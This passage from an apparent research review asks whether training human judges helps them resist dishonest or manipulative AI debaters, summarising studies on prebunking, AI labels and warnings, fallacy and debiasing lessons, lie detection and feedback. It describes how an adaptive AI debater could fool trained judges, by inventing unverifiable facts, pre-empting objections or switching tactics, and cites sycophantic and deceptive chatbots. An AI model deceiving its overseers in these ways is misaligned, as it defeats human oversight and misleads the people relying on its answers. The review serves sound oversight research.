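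*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which surveyed 5,432 registered voters around the 2024 US presidential election. Nearly nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article.

In the treatment group, the chatbot introduced two rumours on one topic, either non-citizens voting or errors in voter rolls. It explained what was wrong with each rumour, asked for the person's reaction and answered questions. The control group had a similar conversation, or read a similar article, on a neutral subject such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 people answered the questions again. These are the differences between the treatment and control groups on scales from 0 to 10:

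| Outcome | Straight after | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the lesson refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 | +0.08, not significant |

The lesson did more than cancel the immediate effect of the false articles. Belief in the refuted rumours rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the treatment group. The gain in election confidence was harder to detect later because the election result moved Democrats' and Republicans' confidence by much more.

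Participants read false articles only about their own topic, so the experiment didn't test whether they would keep doubting the other topic's rumours after reading false articles about them. The larger effect on the other topic is therefore limited evidence that the lesson protects people against claims it didn't cover. The topics are also closely related, since both concern ineligible names on voter rolls, and the chatbot could draw on general facts about election security.

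Conversation seems to have added little to the lesson. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, although only 624 people received an article, too few to detect a small difference. Members of the team ran another experiment with 4,293 voters, using only articles. Savat reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (2026) that belief in a rumour rose by 0.43 points among voters who read a false article without prebunking, and fell slightly among those who received prebunking first. The benefit was smaller a week later.

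Relying on an AI teacher may also weaken people's own skills. Rani, Danry and Liang (2025) found that AI help with spotting misinformation worked immediately, but that people may have become worse at spotting it themselves over the following weeks.

In both chatbot experiments, the attack was a fixed text that could not adapt to what people had learned. The experiments show that an AI can deliver a lesson, but they did not test whether the lesson would hold against an AI that argues back.

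### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an argument comes from an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw an "expert AI" label and people who saw no label differed by only 0.11 points.

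Labels reduce belief more when they are applied to AI-generated images than to written arguments, possibly because a fake photograph is worthless as evidence, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

In live conversations, revealing what the AI is trying to do helps people resist its arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. At least 98% of people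 in every group recognised they had talked to an AI, so the plain label gave them almost no new information.

A general warning can also help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Also telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.

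Other warnings have failed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than those who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels were not enough to make shoppers notice that a chatbot was persuading them.

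These results may differ because the AIs took different sides. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against people's views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale. The chatbot in the conflict study agreed with its users, who had less reason to look for objections. If this explanation is right, warnings would protect judges least against a debater who defends what they already believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide some evidence against this explanation, since they found no sign that revealing the chatbot's instructions prompted less counterarguing among people who already supported the policy.

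### A warning or a refutation?

None of these studies directly compared warning people with teaching them a refutation. In inoculation theory, a warning supplies the threat without the refutational preemption. It gives people a reason to discount everything the AI says, but not the specific reason to reject a particular claim that a refutation would provide.

The two successful warning studies measured opinions on political questions, many of which have no agreed right answer. A warning that made people resist good arguments as much as bad ones would have looked just as successful, so these results don't show that warnings improve discernment.

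Debate judges already know most of what these warnings reveal, including which answer each debater is defending, so a warning may help them less than it helped the people in these studies.

For unsolved questions, nobody can prepare refutations like those in the election study, so judges would have to learn to refute manipulative techniques instead. None of these studies tested that kind of lesson against a conversational AI.

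### Which checks do the studies pass?

All five defences in this table fall well short of the five checks for a study of judge training:

| Defence | Untaught tactics | Attacker re-optimised | Honest arguments | Delay | Results by tactic and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic | Partly | No | Partly | No | By scenario only |
| Conversational Inoculation | No | No | No | No | By topic only |
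| Election chatbot | Partly | No | No | About a week | By topic and party |
| General warning | Not applicable | No | No | No | By topic and strategy |
| Revealing the AI's instructions | Not applicable | No | No | No | By issue |

LLMimic only partly passes the first check. Its hotel agent often appealed to scarcity, which the game doesn't appear to cover, but Fan and colleagues don't report how well players resisted each tactic. The charity appeal is a rough substitute for an honest argument. The election study measured belief in rumours that the lessons hadn't covered, but didn't show people articles promoting those rumours.

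No attacker in the table searched again after the training. LLMimic would be a good place to start testing attackers that do, because its agents already converse and researchers can easily change their instructions.

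## Does teaching people to evaluate arguments make them harder to mislead?

Many courses try to teach people to judge arguments in general instead of refuting particular claims for them, but the courses differ widely in what they ask people to learn.

A hospital is deciding whether to rely on a new blood test. A debater argues that the test is reliable because all forty patients it flagged last year were ill, and adds that the critics just want doctors to go back to guessing. The debater never mentions the patients the test cleared. If sixty of them were ill, the test missed more cases than it caught.

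| Lesson | What a trained judge might do with this argument |
|---|---|
| Naming fallacies | Call the remark about guessing a straw man, because it swaps the critics' real position for a sillier one |
| Mapping the structure | Write "the test is reliable" at the top and the forty patients below it, and notice the unstated premise that the test missed few people |
| Correcting a bias | Ask what would prove the claim wrong, and look for ill patients whom the test had cleared |
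| Spotting lies | Look for signs of invention, such as vagueness about who checked on the forty patients |
| Following a checklist | Ask in turn whether there is evidence, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the speaker has answered the objections |

The straw man is the easiest flaw to see but the least important. A judge who knew only the names of fallacies might reject the argument because of the remark about guessing, then accept it once the debater removed that remark.

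### Naming fallacies

An *informal fallacy* is an argument whose reasons don't support its conclusion well enough, usually because of their content rather than their logical form. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, gave 58 German students a half-hour written lesson on five of them. For each fallacy, the lesson gave readers two or three questions for telling it from a fair argument. For example, a warning that one thing will lead to another is a slippery slope only if nothing supports the claimed links. Another 58 students had a lesson of similar length on fake news.

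About a week later, the students who had studied fallacies scored 1.07 standard deviations higher than the other group on a test of twelve fallacious arguments. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 86% of these students beat the average student in the other group. But everyone answered four revision questions about their own lesson just before the test, which made the delay less demanding. The scoring also ignored three sound arguments that the researchers had mixed in, so a student could have earned full marks for spotting fallacies, which made up half of the score, by calling every argument fallacious. The other half, for explaining the flaw, was harder to earn that way.

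The students also rated the accuracy of twelve short news stories, half of them fake. On a scale from 0 (no discernment) to 1 (perfect discernment), the fallacy group scored 0.16 and the fake-news group 0.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every student had taken one of the two lessons, so the experiment can't show whether both lessons helped or neither did. The fallacy group rated the news as slightly more accurate overall, which suggests that learning about fallacies made students less suspicious than learning about fake news did.

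Students who did well on the fallacy test were better at telling real news from fake. Hruschka and Appel take this as a sign that the lesson improved discernment by teaching people to recognise fallacies. But careful students would probably do well on both tests whatever they had studied.

### Mapping an argument

Argument mapping takes far longer to learn. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week Princeton seminar in which 105 first-year students drew philosophers' arguments as tree diagrams. Students put the conclusion at the top, with reasons and objections below it, and had to fill in unstated premises. Each week they spent three hours in class and about five and a half hours on exercises, or roughly 100 hours over the whole seminar, and received individual comments.

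The researchers measured progress with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. By the end, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start, compared with 0.5 more among 56 students who hadn't taken the seminar. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations. Part of this difference arose because the seminar students started with lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the benefit at 1.5 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.3.

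The researchers couldn't assign students at random, although they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place in the seminar. They also can't tell how much the diagrams contributed, because the seminar included intensive practice and feedback. The size of the measured effect also depends on the test. In some recent studies of argument mapping, students answered LSAT questions and took a popular test of critical thinking, and the effect on the LSAT questions was only a third as large as the effect on the other test.

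Other research suggests that people can learn to reason better about arguments. Hruschka and Appel cite earlier evidence, including two meta-analyses, that critical thinking can be taught. A review by Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, links skill in argument to better academic results, such as deeper learning in science and more effective writing. These findings support teaching argument in schools, but they are weaker evidence about debate judges, because exam questions aren't written to mislead people who have taken a particular course.

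### Correcting a bias

A US intelligence research agency funded computer games meant to reduce the biases that affect intelligence analysts. In one, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour and has to make judgements on limited evidence. After each level, players get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own choices were, and practice problems.

One of the game's targets is *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. Suppose a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and the baker credits the honey. Baking the same cake again would do little to test that belief. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar, keep the other ingredients, and see whether the cake is still good.

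In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues randomly assigned 243 people to play the game for about an hour or to watch a half-hour video about the same three biases. According to City, University of London, where one of the researchers worked, the game reduced the biases by about 46% immediately and 35% in the long term, while the video reduced them by 19% and 20%. But immediately afterwards, the viewers were better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59.

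The researchers tested six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game had taught. The table shows how far players improved on their own starting scores, in standard deviations:

| | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the game taught | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Forms the game didn't teach | 0.79 | 0.65 |

This is some of the best evidence that a lesson can help with new forms of the same error. Improvement seems to have lasted better on the untaught forms, but after two months taught and untaught forms did not differ significantly once Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for starting scores.

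The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video became less biased over the following eight weeks, though they improved less than people who had played a debiasing game.

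### A decision nobody had warned them about

People taking a laboratory test know that someone is checking their reasoning, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have suspected that debiasing works only with such a reminder. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this by giving the detective game to business students in Paris, who later faced a confirmation-bias problem in an ordinary class without being told that the two were connected.

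The problem was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and by itself it looked inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Relying on the first graph alone is the same mistake as judging the blood test only by the patients it flagged.

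Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. That is a relative fall of 19%, though the original abstract gave 29%, which doesn't match these shares. Students who had played at least six weeks earlier did slightly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days, but the difference could be due to chance. Trained students were also less confident in whichever decision they made.

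The researchers compared students who happened to play before the class with those who played after it, rather than assigning them at random. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people check their first answer, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But the gap in how many chose to race was larger among students who played within three days of the class, before or after, and those students had less reason to differ. Among them, 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race.

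Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that followed people for at least two weeks or tested whether debiasing changed real behaviour in a new setting. They found twelve that measured retention, and only one of these, the Paris experiment, also tested real transfer. They describe its effect as transfer in about 19% of the students, mistaking a relative fall for a share of the students. The actual difference was about 13 students in every hundred. Their more important objection is that the students may have learned a "trick", looking for contrary evidence whenever someone hands them a hypothesis, without changing their general way of thinking.

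A trick like that could still be valuable to a debate judge. A debate would make it easier to use in one respect, because an honest opponent could put the two graphs side by side. But a dishonest debater who knew the trick could present some weak contrary evidence and refute it, so that the judge felt no need to look further. Even without such a debater, nearly six in ten trained students made the wrong decision.

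There is much less evidence that a course protects people against biases it doesn't cover. Morewedge and colleagues cite findings that philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics, and that doctors, like patients, change their minds about a treatment depending on whether they are told its survival rate or its death rate.

### Spotting lies

People detect lies with an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 controlled studies and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.42 for lies and 0.06 for truths, and the gain for truths was not statistically significant. Accuracy on truths didn't fall, so the trained participants had not simply become more suspicious of everything. When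 a course taught the signs of a truthful statement instead, only accuracy on truths improved, so a course for judges would probably need to teach the signs of both lying and truthfulness.

Lessons about what speakers say worked better than lessons about voice or body language. This is good for debate judges, who usually have only text. But training based on the habits of human liars may not help against an AI. A person inventing a story may struggle to supply convincing details, whereas a language model can write them as easily for a false answer as for a true one. The two debaters are also often copies of the same model, so they will tend to write alike.

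### Judges who do it for a living

Trial judges spend years weighing opposing arguments, so their reasoning is a rough test of what long training can do. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) tested 252 Florida judges on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges said ten. On average the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, about as many as students at good universities, and judges with more years on the bench did no better than those with fewer.

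The same researchers found errors in judges' legal decisions too, not only in their answers to conference puzzles, which have no consequences and may get less care than cases in court. They asked judges to set damages for an injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case, which argued that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. All but two rejected the motion, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who never saw it. Seeing the $75,000 figure seems to have lowered the average award by almost 30%, even though nearly all of these judges had recognised that the argument was bad.

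High numbers influenced judges as well. In a similar case, telling them that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million at a settlement conference raised the median award from $700,000 to $1 million. Judges did better when deciding whether the police had good grounds for a search. Guthrie and colleagues think this was because the question made them work through a familiar body of case law.

These experiments show that experienced judges still make some errors, but not how much experience helps, because no one without legal training decided the same cases. In a later review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) call judges excellent decision makers on the whole and point out that researchers have concentrated on their failings. No study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases such errors affect. Judges rarely find out whether a decision was right,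 since appeals are slow and many cases settle first. Debate judges who quickly found out whether they were right might learn more from the same amount of practice.

### Checklists and written reasons

Guthrie and colleagues suggest giving judges training, scripts, checklists and more time, and having them write out their reasons. These measures are meant to make judges check a first impression before acting on it. They compare this to a dermatologist who recognises a growth at a glance, then goes through its features one by one in case the first impression was wrong.

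Liu and colleagues propose that judges in AI debates assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. They say similar measures have made courtroom decisions more consistent between judges. But according to Rachlinski and Wistrich, sentences in US federal courts still vary considerably between judges, despite detailed guidelines.

Consistency could also make the majority verdict in a debate less accurate. Suppose nine judges vote on each debate, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time, because five or more judges rarely err on the same debate. Now suppose a checklist cuts each judge's error rate to 25%, but all nine make their mistakes on the same debates. The majority will then be wrong 25% of the time.

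This is an extreme case, because a real checklist wouldn't make judges identical. But researchers who test a checklist should measure whether judges start to make the same mistakes, as well as how many mistakes each judge makes.

### Good reasoning from a false premise

In none of these experiments could anyone rewrite the misleading material for people who had taken the course. The outcomes are average scores on fixed tests, or a single decision about a fixed case. To see what an attacker might do, suppose that the dishonest debater in the earlier blood test argument knows all five lessons.

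The debater drops the remark about guessing. It then says that the hospital followed up the 900 patients whom the test had cleared, that two doctors examined each of them over the next six months, and that none was ill. In fact, nobody followed up the patients. But the argument now contains no fallacy, and its map has no missing premise. The account is detailed, and a judge who looks for evidence against the claim finds that the debater has already dealt with the obvious objection.

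If the honest debater points this out, the judge has two contradictory statements about what the hospital did, and skill in evaluating arguments doesn't help the judge decide which to believe.

Lessons in argument may therefore push dishonest debaters from bad reasoning towards invented facts. That would help where the judge can check the facts, for instance by looking up a quotation or repeating a calculation. But if the judge can't see the follow-up records, one who has mastered all five lessons could be as easy to mislead about the blood test as an untrained one.

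## Do judges improve when they practise and are told the right answer?

In practice with feedback, a judge reads a debate, gives a verdict and a probability, and then sees the right answer and a score. Unlike lessons in argument, this does not require a teacher who knows in advance what misleads people. After enough debates, the judge may become wary of tricks that no textbook describes.

Two debate experiments gave judges weeks or months of practice, but neither measured how much the judges learned from it. Most of the evidence on feedback therefore comes from other fields, where the results are mixed.

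### Scoring a judge's confidence

Judges who are told only "right" or "wrong" get the same feedback for a lucky guess as for a well-founded verdict. Researchers therefore also ask judges how sure they are. A judge is *calibrated* if the answers they call 70% likely are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Judges can learn to exaggerate their confidence from a badly designed score. Suppose the score is the probability the judge gave to the right answer. A judge who is 70% sure can expect to score 0.58 by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.68 by claiming to be 95% sure (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). Under a *proper scoring rule*, judges get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

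*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used a logarithmic rule of this kind. Its debaters argued over a question about a short story that the judge couldn't read, and the judge's score was:

score = log₂(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. For a judge who is 70% sure, the possible reports work out like this:

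| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −1.35 |

Exaggerating gains the judge 0.44 points when the answer is right but costs 2.58 when it is wrong.

Judges don't always understand such rules. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a quadratic rule, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth. This rule also rewards honesty, but many judges thought they would do best by always claiming to be as sure as possible. The researchers removed the score and had the judges play a calibration game for an hour or two instead.

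A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be weak against one tactic. Suppose a judge says "90% sure" after every debate. One debate in ten uses jargon, and the judge is right in 40% of those and just under 96% of the rest. That makes the judge right 90% of the time overall, which looks like perfect calibration. But a debater who always uses jargon would win 60% of its debates against this judge, who would still be 90% sure each time.

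### Right for the wrong reason

Judges who are told the right answer learn whether their verdict was correct, but not whether they had good grounds for it. In the encrypted passwords example, a judge might vote for the honest debater because its sentences were shorter. The judge would be told the verdict was correct, and might go on favouring short sentences.

Judges can also reason well and still get the answer wrong if the honest debater leaves out the decisive evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of such debates.

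With this much noise, people learn slowly from outcomes alone. Suppose one habit leads a judge to the right answer 60% of the time and another does no better than chance. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing groups of judges, the judge would need about 385 debates with each habit to detect the difference reliably. A judge who sees the answers to a few dozen debates could easily drop the better habit after some bad luck.

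Judges should learn faster from feedback on their reasoning, because it can identify the mistake in a single debate. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. Judges learned not to trust a debater merely for answering their questions, and to ask a lone consultant for evidence against the other answer. But the participants took turns as debaters, so the sessions also helped participants arguing for the wrong answer. One tip for dishonest consultants was to tell judges who asked for evidence supporting the other answer that the story contained none.

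Reviewing the reasoning takes an expert's time, and the expert may pick out the wrong mistake. It also isn't always better. In the inoculation games, right-or-wrong feedback alone worked at least as well as also asking players to name the manipulation technique.

### From superforecasters to superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell based their case for training judges on research into forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed ahead for years. These "superforecasters" improved with careful practice and did even better in teams. Among forecasters in general, a brief course in probability was still improving predictions one to two years later.

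Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges". They pointed out that psychologists usually want to know how ordinary people behave, but AI developers can train their judges and dismiss those who remain unreliable. Developers could also teach judges to recognise the kinds of question they can't answer well, and then stop AI systems from pretending to answer those questions.

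Finding good judges is difficult when nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people given more time, or of known experts, but warned that any such filter could introduce its own bias. Khan and colleagues tried a version of this, starting with 30 judges and keeping 21 after removing those who agreed least with the others or wrote poor explanations. When they checked the answers afterwards, they found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

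That is encouraging, but agreement is a good guide only when most judges are right. If a trick fools seven judges in ten, the three who see through it will disagree with the majority and may lose their places. Filtering judges by agreement could therefore raise average accuracy while removing those best able to resist the most effective manipulation.

Forecasting is probably also easier to learn than judging debates, because nobody arranges elections or wars to exploit what a particular forecaster has learned, whereas a debater can exploit what a judge has learned. Irving and Askell saw this problem and wanted to measure judges only against debaters who had practised. Otherwise, honest debaters might win an experiment only because the liars were beginners.

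### Practice in the debate experiments

In the earliest of these experiments with human judges, people were about as accurate with debate arguments as without them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Both experiments compared people who read arguments with people who didn't, so they can't show whether judges improve with practice.

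Later experiments had better results, with judges who practised more:

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Drawn from 19 people, mostly student debaters | 21 hired workers |
| Debaters | People, and GPT-4 in some debates | AI models |
| Right answer shown | After every debate | After 24 practice questions only |
| Incentive | Hourly pay and a leaderboard | $35 an hour |
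| Accuracy after debate | 84% with human debaters | 88% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 74% with human consultants | 78% |
| Accuracy as practice increased | Not reported | Not reported |

The experiments differed in too many other ways to credit practice for the improvement over Parrish and colleagues' results. In the earlier experiments, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and may have paid less attention to the arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop.

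The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so judges generally had more experience by the time they faced a lone consultant. The judges were still less accurate than in debates, so practice can't explain debate's advantage and may have made it look smaller than it was.

Khan and colleagues stopped telling judges the right answers after the first week so that learning wouldn't affect the results. The judges then worked through several batches of questions, and their accuracy in debates they read without taking part ranged from 86% to 92%. The questions, AI models and instructions changed between batches, so these figures don't form a learning curve, but they suggest that weeks of practice without answers made no dramatic difference.

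In both experiments, the judges' stated confidence didn't match their accuracy. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were more accurate in debates than their stated confidence implied. The calibration game may have helped, but every judge played it, and the researchers capped stated confidence at 95%.

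Better-calibrated judges are also more useful in groups. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers to the same question and gave more weight to the more confident verdicts, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This lends some support to Irving and Askell's idea of assembling superjudges, at least on questions where the judges don't all make the same mistake.

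Some people may be better judges than others. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the top two judged a combined 36 debates between people and got them all right. But one of those perfect records could easily have been luck. If they judged 18 debates each, someone of average accuracy would have had about a 4% chance of getting them all right, and there were up to 19 judges.

Practice might reduce judges' careless mistakes more than their susceptibility to manipulation. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of wrong verdicts in debates between people, often assigning several causes to one verdict. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after a single round. Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge in only 8%, or about two debates. The scoring may have encouraged haste, because judges lost 0.05 points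 for every extra round. Feedback that corrected these mistakes would improve average accuracy considerably, but it would not show how well the same judges would resist a debater that had learned to manipulate them.

### Lessons at the moment of error

Computer security researchers have run much larger experiments on feedback. A phishing email tricks people into clicking a link that steals their password or installs harmful software. Many employers send their staff fake ones, and anyone who clicks sees a lesson immediately. A debate judge could similarly be given a lesson straight after voting for a liar.

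*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months. In four of the groups, people who clicked were shown training. It was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

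The lessons reduced the average failure rate by just 2%, and the choice of email mattered far more. According to the trade publication HR Dive, 1.8% of employees clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. An attacker who switched from the first email to the second would get about 17 times as many clicks.

The result was poor partly because few people received a lesson at any one time. In a typical exercise, only about 10% of employees clicked, and the rest received no lesson. Yet avoiding one email didn't reliably predict how someone would do later, and more than half of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. If judges received lessons only after mistakes, a judge who voted correctly by luck would also miss out.

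More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users completed the material. People who completed the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among people who completed the static pages, those who had completed them more often were more likely to click later.

Other research casts doubt on whether the content of the lessons matters. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 14,000 employees in which people who received lessons did slightly worse than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up by the same team, lessons worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of failing again. The main benefit may have come from reminding people that phishing exists. Debate judges have little need for a similar reminder, because they already know that one side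 may be lying.

Debate judges would be much better suited to training than busy hospital staff, because reading carefully is their job and developers can pay them to finish a lesson. The hospital trial therefore probably understates how much feedback could help judges. But unlike either debate experiment, it tested people during ordinary work and compared them with an untrained group.

### Learning when to change one's mind

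Feedback can make judges stubborn if most of their practice rewards them for holding firm. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that language models trained only to resist misleading arguments became better at keeping right answers, but lost much of their ability to accept a correction when they were wrong. Training them only to accept corrections had the opposite effect.

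The paper's alternative, Persuasion-Balanced Training, rewards models both for resisting bad arguments and for accepting good ones. It gave the best overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both. When a strong model discussed questions with a weaker one, the pair did well whichever model spoke first. Without the training, or with training in only one direction, the pair's accuracy depended on the order.

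A simple example shows how the same thing could happen to a human judge. Suppose the judge keeps a right initial answer 70% of the time and gives up a wrong one 60% of the time. After one-sided practice, the figures are 90% and 30%:

| | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics, where the judge starts out right 80% of the time | 68% | 78% |
| Unfamiliar topics, where the judge starts out right 50% of the time | 65% | 60% |

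If all the practice debates were on familiar topics, the judge would seem to improve while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. The second row is closer to the topics in Carro and colleagues' study. A practice set should therefore include many debates in which the judge starts out wrong and the honest debater gives good reason to change sides.

### Practising for questions without answers

The main objection to training judges this way is that feedback requires known answers, but developers want to use debate on questions without them. As Irving and Askell note, if developers already had the answers, they could train AI systems on them directly. Judges therefore have to practise on questions with known answers, and may learn cues that work only on those questions.

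Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment used some skills of this kind. The right answer was whichever one the question's writer had marked as correct, so judges had to consider what the writer probably had in mind, including likely mistakes. This skill helps with a reading test, but not with deciding whether a new drug is safe.

Judges also learned how to tell when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer. Participants found that the model's replies often revealed this if the judge asked about the other answer or requested a summary of the whole story. When GPT-4 acted as a lone consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it was arguing for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, deceived judges 40% of the time. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 might take a smooth, consistent answer as a sign of honesty,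 and so could be deceived by a better liar.

Khan and colleagues designed their training with this objection in mind. Judges saw the right answers only for easy questions about magazine articles, and then faced hard questions about science fiction stories without feedback. The judges were 88% accurate, which shows that people who practise on easy questions can go on to judge harder ones. But the study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the practice helped. Both sets of questions also had the same format, with two possible answers, a text the judge couldn't see, and software that checked the debaters' quotations.

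Hiding a text from judges puts them in roughly the position they will be in when they supervise a more knowledgeable AI. Researchers know the answer and can mark the verdict, but the judge has to rely on the debaters. Suitable questions are limited, since a judge who has read one debate about a story already knows too much to judge another. Khan and colleagues found only 200 for their human judges. They also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Much of what a future AI knows may not come from any text it can quote.

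Another reply is to use questions that have no answer yet but soon will, such as whether a drug trial now under way will succeed. Forecasters already learn from questions like this. Because feedback may take months, judges should write down their reasons when they vote, so that they can later see which ones were mistaken. But neither debater would know for certain which answer was false, so judges would get little practice against deliberate lies. Some of the most important questions, such as whether a plan for controlling a future AI is sound, may not be answered until it is too late to use the answer.

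Developers could also plant errors in real work. For example, they might take a long computer program that nobody has fully checked, insert a fault, and have one debater argue that the altered section is correct. They could mark the judge's verdict on that section without knowing whether the rest of the program works. If they mixed these tests with ordinary debates, as employers do with simulated phishing emails, judges couldn't save their attention for the tests. But judges might learn to spot only the sort of error that people plant, and miss other sorts that a trained debater hides.

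How serious the objection is depends on whether skill at judging in one field carries over to another, a question Irving and Askell raised in 2019. To find out, researchers could have two randomly chosen groups judge the same debates about, say, medicine, and show only one group the right answers. Both groups would then judge debates about computer code without feedback. If the group that saw the answers did better on medicine but no better on code, its practice would be unlikely to help with questions that nobody can check.

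## Does an attacker that adapts to trained judges undo the gains?

Suppose a dishonest debater knows two tactics, the false dilemma and jargon, and each fools an untrained judge 50% of the time. Judges have time for only one course. A course on either tactic cuts that tactic's success rate to 10% and leaves the other's at 50%.

If all the judges study false dilemmas, a debater that keeps using false dilemmas and jargon equally often wins 30% of its debates instead of 50%. A debater that adapts switches to jargon and wins 50% again, so the gain disappears.

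Now suppose the developers pick half the judges at random for each course. Whichever tactic the debater uses, half its judges have studied it and half haven't, so its chance of winning is:

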